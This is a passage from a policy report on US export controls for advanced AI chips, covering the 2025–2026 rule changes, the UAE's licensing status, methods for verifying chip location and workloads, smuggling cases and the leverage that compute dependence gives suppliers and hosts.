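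The scheme suited commercial operators better than governments, because a foreign ministry might object to a data centre that gives its customer list to the US government. Approval in advance also gave American officials fewer chances to stop a shipment, so the scheme depended on what they could learn from reports and visits.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also put controls on the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

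The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Companies in a short list of favoured places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could still buy chips without a licence. For certain transactions, according to JD Supra, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips or rent out access to them outside those places. If the chips totalled more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive that promise before the chips were shipped.

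Most other countries had a national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. Approved companies could exceed it. American cloud companies could get a broad approval to do so, but they had to keep at least half their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the favoured group.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted the rule to keep advanced AI from hostile users while still supplying buyers who accepted security requirements. Chip companies and several of America's partners protested. The favoured list left out many allies, including some EU members, and the rule was complicated even for companies that supported its aims.

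The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It said the rule burdened companies and insulted countries placed in the second tier. It promised a replacement, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), nobody fully established what this would be.

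The loss of the 7% limit got little attention. The limit would have prevented American companies from concentrating their compute in a single host state, the danger Brookings researchers now warn about. No later American rule has included such a limit.

### The Gulf deals and the licences of November 2025

President Trump arrived in the Gulf just as the Diffusion Rule was rescinded, and the deals announced there raised hopes of plentiful chips. But the older licence requirement for the UAE and Saudi Arabia still applied, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that approvals were slow. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years, but in November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

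That number almost certainly applies to each company, rather than to the two combined. Just Security adds that the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At the same power per chip as the Abu Dhabi campus, a data centre of that size runs about 35,000 chips, so the two together would need about 70,000. G42's allowance would fill about half of the 200 megawatts that Khazna has now built for the campus.

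Besides their security and reporting conditions, the licences limited how Chinese companies could use the chips remotely. The Commerce Department also reportedly held back the licences until the UAE acted on its promises to invest in America, so the conditions served commercial as well as security aims.

Critics in Congress repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China. Just Security points out that the approvals came after the Emirati national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. The delays frustrated Emirati leaders. By July 2026, only a first batch of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42.

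### The UAE's move to Group A:5

On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Group A:5, alongside long-standing NATO allies. G42 and other Emirati companies could then buy advanced chips without a licence or the conditions attached to one. Companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence in the UAE, because the requirement that BIS confirmed in May covers them in every foreign country.

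Just Security infers that the administration wanted to revive the stalled investments and reward a close supporter in the war with Iran. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors, which would give US courts and regulators more authority over it.

Just Security's main objection is that Washington gave up its control for very little. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. American officials also lost legal authority over the sites and information about them, which may make model weights there harder to protect. The limits on Chinese remote access were conditions of the export licences, so they ended when the licence requirement did. Saudi Arabia and Israel will probably ask for the same treatment.

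The licensing system was slow, which was a fair reason to change it, but the Commerce Department could have sped up approvals and kept the conditions, much as the 2024 scheme was designed to do. A future administration could also reverse the UAE's status, so an operator planning a ten-year project there cannot count on that status lasting.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026, NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of renting American AI chips to Chinese companies. On 16 November BIS released a rule against large-scale renting of this kind, and it took effect three days later. The government's reasoning, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models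 that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to match the controls on remote access to those on physical shipments.

A supplier now needs a licence when all of the following are true:

1. It is sending, or changing the use of, an advanced AI chip or a server that contains one.
2. The chip is for a data centre outside the United States, in any country.
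3. That data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
4. The supplier knows this.
5. The work is not a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online shop.

BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data centre in Norway could need a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

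Nvidia rates its B300, a current Blackwell chip, at about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second. Multiplying 15,000 by four bits gives a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of these chips reach the threshold. They would fill just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets. Reaching the threshold with the older H100 would take about 760 chips.

A cluster of that size is far too small for frontier training. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run would have taken more than three years on 760 H100s. But 200 B300s can run a finished model for many users or adapt one to a new task. In the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, Chinese tenants could rent less than 0.3% of the chips before the operator needed a licence.

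BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that operate as a single system by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among its own buildings. Suppose an operator rents 100 B300s to Chinese companies at each of three sites. Each site provides 6 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but if the three are linked, the total is 18 million and the operator needs a licence.

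A tenant might still rent 150 chips from each of 100 unrelated operators, for a total of 15,000. That would work for inference, but much less well for a large training run. If the tenant connected the sites itself, BIS might treat them as linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together, because both will affect operators with many locations.

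Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very probably true, and BIS can infer it when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign fabs to check their customers carefully, including direct and indirect ownership. A tenant registered in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen therefore counts as Chinese, and an operator that never asked who owned it would have a poor excuse. A supplier that checked its customers and was deceived would be in a much stronger position, which gives dishonest tenants a reason to hide their ownership.

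**Chips already abroad.** The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Sites that were already serving such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS can enforce that penalty by refusing to let the owner of a cluster in Johor, for example, buy another one, although it can't switch off the existing cluster.

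### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, which means moving chips to a place or user that the seller's government did not permit. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are due every month, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

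There is evidence of large-scale diversion. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A rule on renting can't stop smuggling and may encourage it by closing the legal alternative, which is a reason to have the licence requirement as well.

The exemption puts domestic cloud companies in the five host countries at a disadvantage. Microsoft only has to report the chips it brings into Malaysia, while a Malaysian cloud company needs permission to import them. This will make it harder for Malaysia's government to get a domestic operator if it wants one for the same reasons that Germany turned to Deutsche Telekom.

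BIS also made foreign fabs harder to use for chip designers in countries that face a licence requirement. A fab must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip, and these designers now have fewer ways to show that theirs is not. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, a lower status under American export rules or new licence requirements.

### What the November rule restores in the UAE

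The remote-access control applies in every foreign country, including the UAE despite its new status. It restores part of what critics said the July change removed.

| Period | G42's chip purchases | Chinese companies renting in the UAE | Security and reporting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until July 2026 | Licence needed | Limits written into licences | Written into licences |
| July to November 2026 | No licence needed | No limit specific to renting | None from chip licences |
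| Since 19 November 2026 | No licence needed unless the site serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | None unless a site needs a licence |

The United States again controls large-scale renting by Chinese companies, although existing services can continue until February while their operators seek licences. Renting below the threshold remains unrestricted, as does renting for recommender systems.

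The security conditions have not returned. An Emirati site with no Chinese tenants can buy any number of chips without showing BIS how it protects them. The UAE is also outside the group of five countries where even American companies must account for their chips every month. An American developer that wants strong protection for its weights in Abu Dhabi must now secure it by contract or persuade the American and Emirati governments to agree on it.

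Under the old limit, a licence could set terms to suit a particular site. The new November rule depends instead on what suppliers know about their customers, so it will work only as well as the suppliers' checks and BIS's ability to verify them.

### Objections and remaining gaps

The rule has strong supporters in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it, saying it closed a loophole that China had used for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, Select Committee, 2026).

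Part of that loophole is still open in the United States. The Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in American data centres under both Biden and Trump, Rogelberg reported in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026). The November rule doesn't apply there because those chips have not been exported. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). American authorities can at least demand records from a data centre in Virginia and order it to stop providing access, but a model that a Chinese company trains there is just as capable as one it trains in Malaysia.

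Washington's policy on selling chips to China is also hard to reconcile with the rule, because a Chinese company might get permission to own Nvidia H200s in Shanghai while the data centre operator it rents from in Jakarta is still waiting for a licence to rent out the same model. Under terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026, BIS considers sales of chips such as the H200 to Chinese buyers case by case. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to US customers, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that this policy is ambiguous, hard to enforce and likely to help China build better frontier models.

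Lawyers have complained about how BIS issued the rule. BIS did not ask for comments first, as Johnson reported, but will accept them until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster also disputes what BIS says about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese tenants. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could be investigated for arrangements they had reason to think were legal.

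The rule's authorship is also unusual. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen another BIS rule written outside the bureau. BIS will still have to interpret a text it did not write and decide on licence applications, so operators can expect some uncertainty about borderline cases.

### China's draft controls

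In October 2026, China proposed its own controls on AI exports. If they take effect, a government that runs Chinese models on American-designed chips may have to follow both Chinese and American licensing decisions.

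## Verifying where chips are and what they compute

An export licence can require chips to stay in Malaysia and limit who may rent them. The officials who wrote it cannot see inside the data centre, so they need ways to check whether the chips are still at the approved site, who is using them, and what they are computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that could be running within about a year. Most cover only one of these three things, so a site can pass a stock count while renting every chip to a forbidden customer.

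### Counting chips and inspecting sites

The simplest check is an audit of serial numbers. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records to the data centre. But the sellers and buyers write those records themselves, and chips become hard to trace once they pass to small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because a moderately resourced smuggler can defeat it.

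Inspectors can also visit the site and compare the machines with a list of what should be there. The list must be accurate, but BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer over time, which may differ from how many should be at the site today. Data centres approved under the 2024 scheme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but ordinary record-keeping rules don't require such logs.

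Even a careful count can miss smuggled chips. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators set up non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. An inspector who only read the stickers would have found every server present. Switching on a random sample of servers and checking each chip's identity by remote attestation would expose any dummies in the sample.

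Video inspections cost less than visits, but an operator could fake the video with AI. Auditors can make this harder by asking staff without warning to open a particular server or hold up a code, for example.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. About 300 requests would give a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of a large stock was missing. The first buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold 70,000 chips, and 300 chips may be no more than the site replaces in a normal year, since one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that 0.45% needed replacing annually. The deadline would make cheating expensive but not impossible, because a smuggler could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours.

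All these methods check only sites that inspectors already know about. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear facilities in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. Likewise, even a perfect audit in Johor would not detect an unregistered cluster elsewhere.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove its own location because no signal travels faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed a check based on this limit in 2024, which adds timing to remote attestation. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge to sign, measures how long the reply takes, and uses that time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

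Light in fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most 100 × *t* kilometres from the landmark that sent the signal. With several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles around them overlap. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

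A delayed reply widens the circle within which the chip could be. Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be just across the border in Johor. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres, which rules out China. If congestion or an indirect cable route delays the reply to 25 milliseconds, the radius grows to 2,500 kilometres and the circle includes part of southern China, so the reply can't show whether the chip is there or in Johor. An operator can slow a reply down but can't speed it up beyond the limit set by the speed of light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near.

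A smuggler might leave a relay in Johor that forwards each challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. The detour adds at least 26 milliseconds, so the server will reject the reply if its limit is 5 milliseconds, but accept it if the limit is set at 50 milliseconds to avoid failing correctly located chips on a busy network.

In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate that each millisecond of slack in the allowed reply time lets a reply be relayed from about 100 kilometres further away without detection. They simulated a 5G radio built into the chip's package, which would avoid delays from the server's own software. Reply times varied by 39 milliseconds on an ordinary 5G service, but by only 2.6 milliseconds with their design, which rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away. The simulation had only one device on an otherwise idle network,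 whereas a real site would have thousands of chips.

If a smuggler has extracted the chip's secret key, a relay can sign the reply itself, without a detour to the chip. The 2025 attacks on attestation keys make this a serious worry. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) discusses one possible defence, which is to identify a chip by physical quirks that are harder to copy than a key.

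The method also doesn't work until a chip is installed, and smugglers often divert chips in transit. If a central register shows where each chip should be, a chip that never comes online can at least prompt an inspection.

### Tests on real networks and Nvidia's software

The best public measurements come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). The researchers rented chips from cloud providers and tried to confirm where they were. For one Nvidia B200, they used 169 small measuring devices from RIPE Atlas, a public network, and discarded one because its reading was physically impossible. The nearest remaining device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was within 79 kilometres of it. Together, the measurements placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

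Results were much worse with fewer landmarks nearby. For a machine in Bulgaria, the smallest circle from 30 landmarks had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which was too large to rule out Reykjavik.

These tests would help a German ministry confirm that its provider runs its work in Germany. They are weaker evidence about smugglers. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint of the chip would defeat a relay. But they took the fingerprint separately from their probes, which timed the server's network connection, so the tests didn't show that the fingerprinted chip had sent the fast replies.

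Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia has developed its own version, which estimates a chip's country from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

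Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. In its launch announcement, Nvidia describes inventory lists, health alerts and checks for altered firmware, but doesn't mention any location check based on communication delay. Installing the software is optional, so a smuggler can leave it out. The firmware checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not the H100.

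### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of verification for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version introduced in May 2025 set a 180-day deadline for location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the bill, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that it had benefited from the administration's technical help and comments from industry.

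The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Instead of signal delay, the department could accept periodic site audits or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips, according to the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). Microsoft might then satisfy the law for its chips in Malaysia with a signed statement.

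Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by requiring short-notice visits.

Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

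Estimates of the time needed also differ. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years. A treaty between rivals would need better protection against cheating than a first export check, which may explain part of the gap.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the defence bill's negotiated text on 8 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the bill includes the Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) explained that on 9 December the bill still had to go through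 the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. If it passes, the Commerce Department will still have to choose the mechanisms.

### Finding out who the customer is

Before selling or renting out chips, a company is supposed to record the customer's registration, address, owners, directors and planned use, and compare the names with government lists of restricted organisations. A strange order, such as a small furniture importer asking for 5,000 AI chips, should lead to further questions.

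Shell companies pass these checks because they have no history. Suppose a Chinese buyer pays a Malaysian resident to register a company and act as its director. The new company isn't on any restricted list, the registry shows a Malaysian owner, and the business plan describes a local cloud service. The seller can check every document and find nothing wrong. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that shell companies typically relabel the chips, ship them to China and disappear. Some shipments contain as many as 10,000 chips.

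Better databases can reveal hidden links between companies, and outside auditors can confirm that sellers checked their customers. But a check before a sale only covers the customer's situation at that time. A data centre can take on a new tenant, or a tenant can change owners, long after the chips arrive.

The Megaspeed investigation shows how long such cases can take. American officials began investigating the Singapore company in 2024 and visited it with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Officials say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. But Bloomberg found that the company then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

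Nvidia's customers can also buy from server makers, distributors and resellers, so a decision by Nvidia alone may not stop deliveries. It was also hard to establish who ran Megaspeed. According to Stanciuc, a lawyer for Nvidia told a White House official that Alice Huang was less important in the company than she had claimed.

In November 2026 the US government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The investigation does not prove that Megaspeed broke the law. An inspector who found all of the company's chips in Singapore still could not have determined by looking at the racks whether Chinese companies were using them over the network.

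To find that out, an auditor would have to examine the operator's billing records and logs of which customer used which chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes such audits more useful, because operators now need to know whether their Chinese tenants together exceed the TPP threshold. A tenant could still divide its work among several operators, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warnings, as banks do about fraud.

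### How many chips smugglers move

Court cases give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The date and number of defendants suggest this is the Supermicro case. In October police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators pieced such cases together from shipping and payment records months or years later.

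Estimates of the total are higher. A Financial Times investigation found that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts and Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute also point to a large trade. These figures use different units and cover different periods, so adding them would count some chips twice. Still, they are hard to reconcile with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

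### Telling training from inference

A government may also need to know what a permitted customer is doing. The US government, for example, would want to know whether OpenAI was training new models in Abu Dhabi or only answering users' questions there.

Power draw is one clue to what chips are computing, because training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, which produces a regular pattern in the power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the power going to a single Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it.

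That result is for work that nobody had tried to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training that they had disguised as inference in four ways. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also tests disguises, using readings that chips already collect. Of its 93 training workloads, 59 imitate inference or non-AI work. The same paper cites a 2026 method called WAVE, which identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but made them take 13 to 54 times as long. An operator might accept that slowdown for a spot check but not for continuous monitoring.

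An accuracy of 97% can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of 70,000 chips are secretly training a model, and a detector classifies every kind of work correctly 97% of the time. It flags 679 of the 700 training chips, but also 2,079 of the other 69,300, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips are training. Looking at many chips together should help, because a large training run synchronises their work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a whole data centre to study whether an off-chip meter could detect this synchronisation and what an operator would have to give up to hide it.

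Network traffic, even when encrypted, is another clue to what chips are computing. Chips training a model exchange large amounts of data with each other and may send little outside the building, while chips running a public chatbot constantly receive questions and return answers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns, however, that methods for classifying computing work depend on training and inference having distinct patterns, and that this distinction could fade. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many trial answers and learns from the best ones. Most of that computing can look like inference even though it produces a new model.

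Billing records can show the most computing a customer could have done. The total number of operations is the chip's peak speed multiplied by the share of that speed in use, the running time and the number of chips. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A customer that used 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40% of peak speed would have done about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of what Meta's Llama 3 cluster could have done in its 54 days at the same efficiency. This total wouldn't show whether the customer trained a small model or served a large one.

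### Signed logs and re-running samples

Stronger evidence requires a record of the work. An operator could log the program, model and data used for each task and give an inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, which would let the inspector detect any later change without seeing the contents. The inspector could then choose a few entries at random, re-run them on trusted machines and compare the results.

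Re-running a sample of the logged work shows whether the operator described it truthfully, but can't reveal work left out of the log. To find omitted work, an inspector has to compare the log with the total work the chips could have done, or record the traffic independently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps, devices examined by both sides that save a random sample of the data passing between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing the recording equipment at the cluster's connection to the outside world. This needs far fewer devices but doesn't observe traffic between the chips.

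These proposals go beyond export enforcement because rival governments would have to trust the same evidence. China would not accept a report from an American chip just because Nvidia had signed it, and the United States would have similar doubts about Huawei. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore describes a system designed to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. The system combines taps with repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring of the equipment.

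Chips built for verification could make this simpler. A design called FlexHEG would add a secure processor that can check compliance with rules and report the results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such a chip could prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing its location. But FlexHEG is still at an early design stage, and chips already in data centres would remain in use for years after a new design went on sale. Each side would also need to trust that the fab had not tampered with the secure processor.

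### Objections from hosts and tenants

Hosts and tenants have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A visit could expose the building's defences or the names of other customers, and a network tap could expose a developer's methods. Measuring signal delay is less intrusive because it reveals only a chip's rough distance and none of its data. Power meters reveal more, including when a company is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal lies below about 20 kilohertz, so a fairly coarse meter may be enough and would probably reveal less. Hosts might also accept independent auditors more readily than American officials, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

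Some buyers suspect that a chip able to report its location can also be switched off from abroad. In 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia says its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

Some proposals for measuring delay also include an off switch, though the measurement doesn't require one. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, a chip works only while it holds a short "lease", which the verifier renews after each successful location check, so cutting the radio link would stop the chip. A host would be right to treat that design differently from one that only reports a location, especially if hospitals or armed forces depended on the site.

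Cost is a weaker objection to delay checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. Frequent site visits would take much more staff time, and BIS is short of staff and modern technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would fix these shortages. Delay checks could therefore cover every connected chip, and inspectors could visit only the sites where something looks wrong.

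Chip companies also fear that built-in controls would drive customers away. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve or erode trust in American technology. Some buyers might prefer Huawei, but it makes too few chips to replace Nvidia soon. Supporters of the Chip Security Act expect sales to grow instead, because Washington could approve exports to Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear that the chips would end up in China.

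### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can prove | Who must cooperate | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number audit | The paperwork is consistent | Seller and owner | Partly |
| On-site inspection | Working chips were present that day | Owner and host government | Yes |
| Random return request | A chosen chip could reach an embassy quickly | Owner | No |
| Signal delay | A chip with a given key was within a certain distance | Chipmaker and operator | Demonstrated, not yet required |
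| Customer check | The declared owners are not on a restricted list | Seller and customer | Yes |
| Audit of rental records | How much compute each named customer received | Operator | Not yet for export checks |
| Power or traffic monitoring | The probable type of work | Operator | Research only |
| Signed logs and re-running | The sampled work matches its description | Operator and tenant | Research only |
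| Purpose-built hardware | The chip followed set rules | Chip designer, fab and governments | Early design |

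## Judging whether a host or supplier could use dependence as pressure

Inspectors can check whether a data centre meets its conditions today, but not whether the host government or the chip supplier will later threaten a cut-off to win a concession on another issue, such as tariffs or arms sales. The force of that threat depends largely on leverage, the difference in how much a cut-off would hurt each side.

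### A test in four questions

A planner can estimate leverage by asking:

1. Can the other party stop the service, legally and physically?
2. How fast would the stop take effect?
3. What would the other party lose?
4. How long would replacement take?

Suppose a government would lose €2 million a day without a foreign cloud service. Its fallback covers the first 10 days, and a replacement takes 100 days to set up. A sudden cut-off would cost it 90 × €2 million, or €180 million. If the supplier would lose €60 million in revenue and trust, the government would lose €120 million more than the supplier, which gives the supplier the advantage.

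The government can close that gap by preparing. If it could switch to a replacement in 40 days, its loss would fall to €60 million, the same as the supplier's. A contract that guarantees 90 days' notice would cut the loss further, because only 10 of the 100 days would then fall after the cut-off, and the fallback covers those.

The gap between the damage a supplier could inflict and its own loss can be misleading when both are large. A supplier that would lose €1 billion to inflict €1.12 billion of damage has a €120 million advantage, but few people would believe its threat. Some losses also have no sensible price, such as losing an intelligence system during a war.

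### Weaponised interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) call it "weaponised interdependence" when a state uses its control over the central points of an economic network to coerce others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term by the bargaining advantage this control gives.

In Farrell and Newman's theory, newcomers to a network tend to connect to whichever bank, platform or supplier already has the most connections, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Companies create these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use them in two ways. In the "panopticon effect", a state with authority over a hub collects information about everyone who uses it. In the "chokepoint effect", it cuts others off from the hub.

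To use dependence as pressure, a state needs legal authority over the hub that other countries depend on, and domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. In bank messaging, the United States and its European allies had both. Washington obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that banks use to send payment instructions, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. On the internet, Washington could collect information from American companies but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off another country.

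AI chips meet both conditions, because US export law already applies to Nvidia's chips abroad and BIS enforces it. The November 2026 rule on remote access could produce both effects. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and BIS can refuse these data centres the licences they need.

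Host states have less leverage than chip suppliers. Farrell and Newman note that goods with many suppliers and no shared network are unlikely to give anyone this kind of power, and many countries can offer land and electricity. A host can still seriously harm a tenant already operating there, but it will find it harder than a chip supplier to keep leverage over new projects.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

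Chinese AI companies are learning how much their use of foreign compute exposes them to American pressure. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, according to the Korean article *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026).

The total capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that the data-centre capacity China's largest technology companies lease abroad will double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly four gigawatts. That implies about two gigawatts now, or a twelfth of the capacity inside China. At the ratio used earlier for Abu Dhabi, two gigawatts could run 700,000 current Nvidia chips, though some of that capacity is probably used for serving videos and other ordinary work. The estimate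 leaves out hundreds of thousands of chips that the companies rent from Western clouds.

Details of some contracts are public. Morales's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance used the chips in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary. That subsidiary provided 73% of 2025 revenue at Nscale, the British company that supplied the chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Tencent will get access to 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. At 60,000 TPP each, those chips would be at about 30 times the new licensing threshold.

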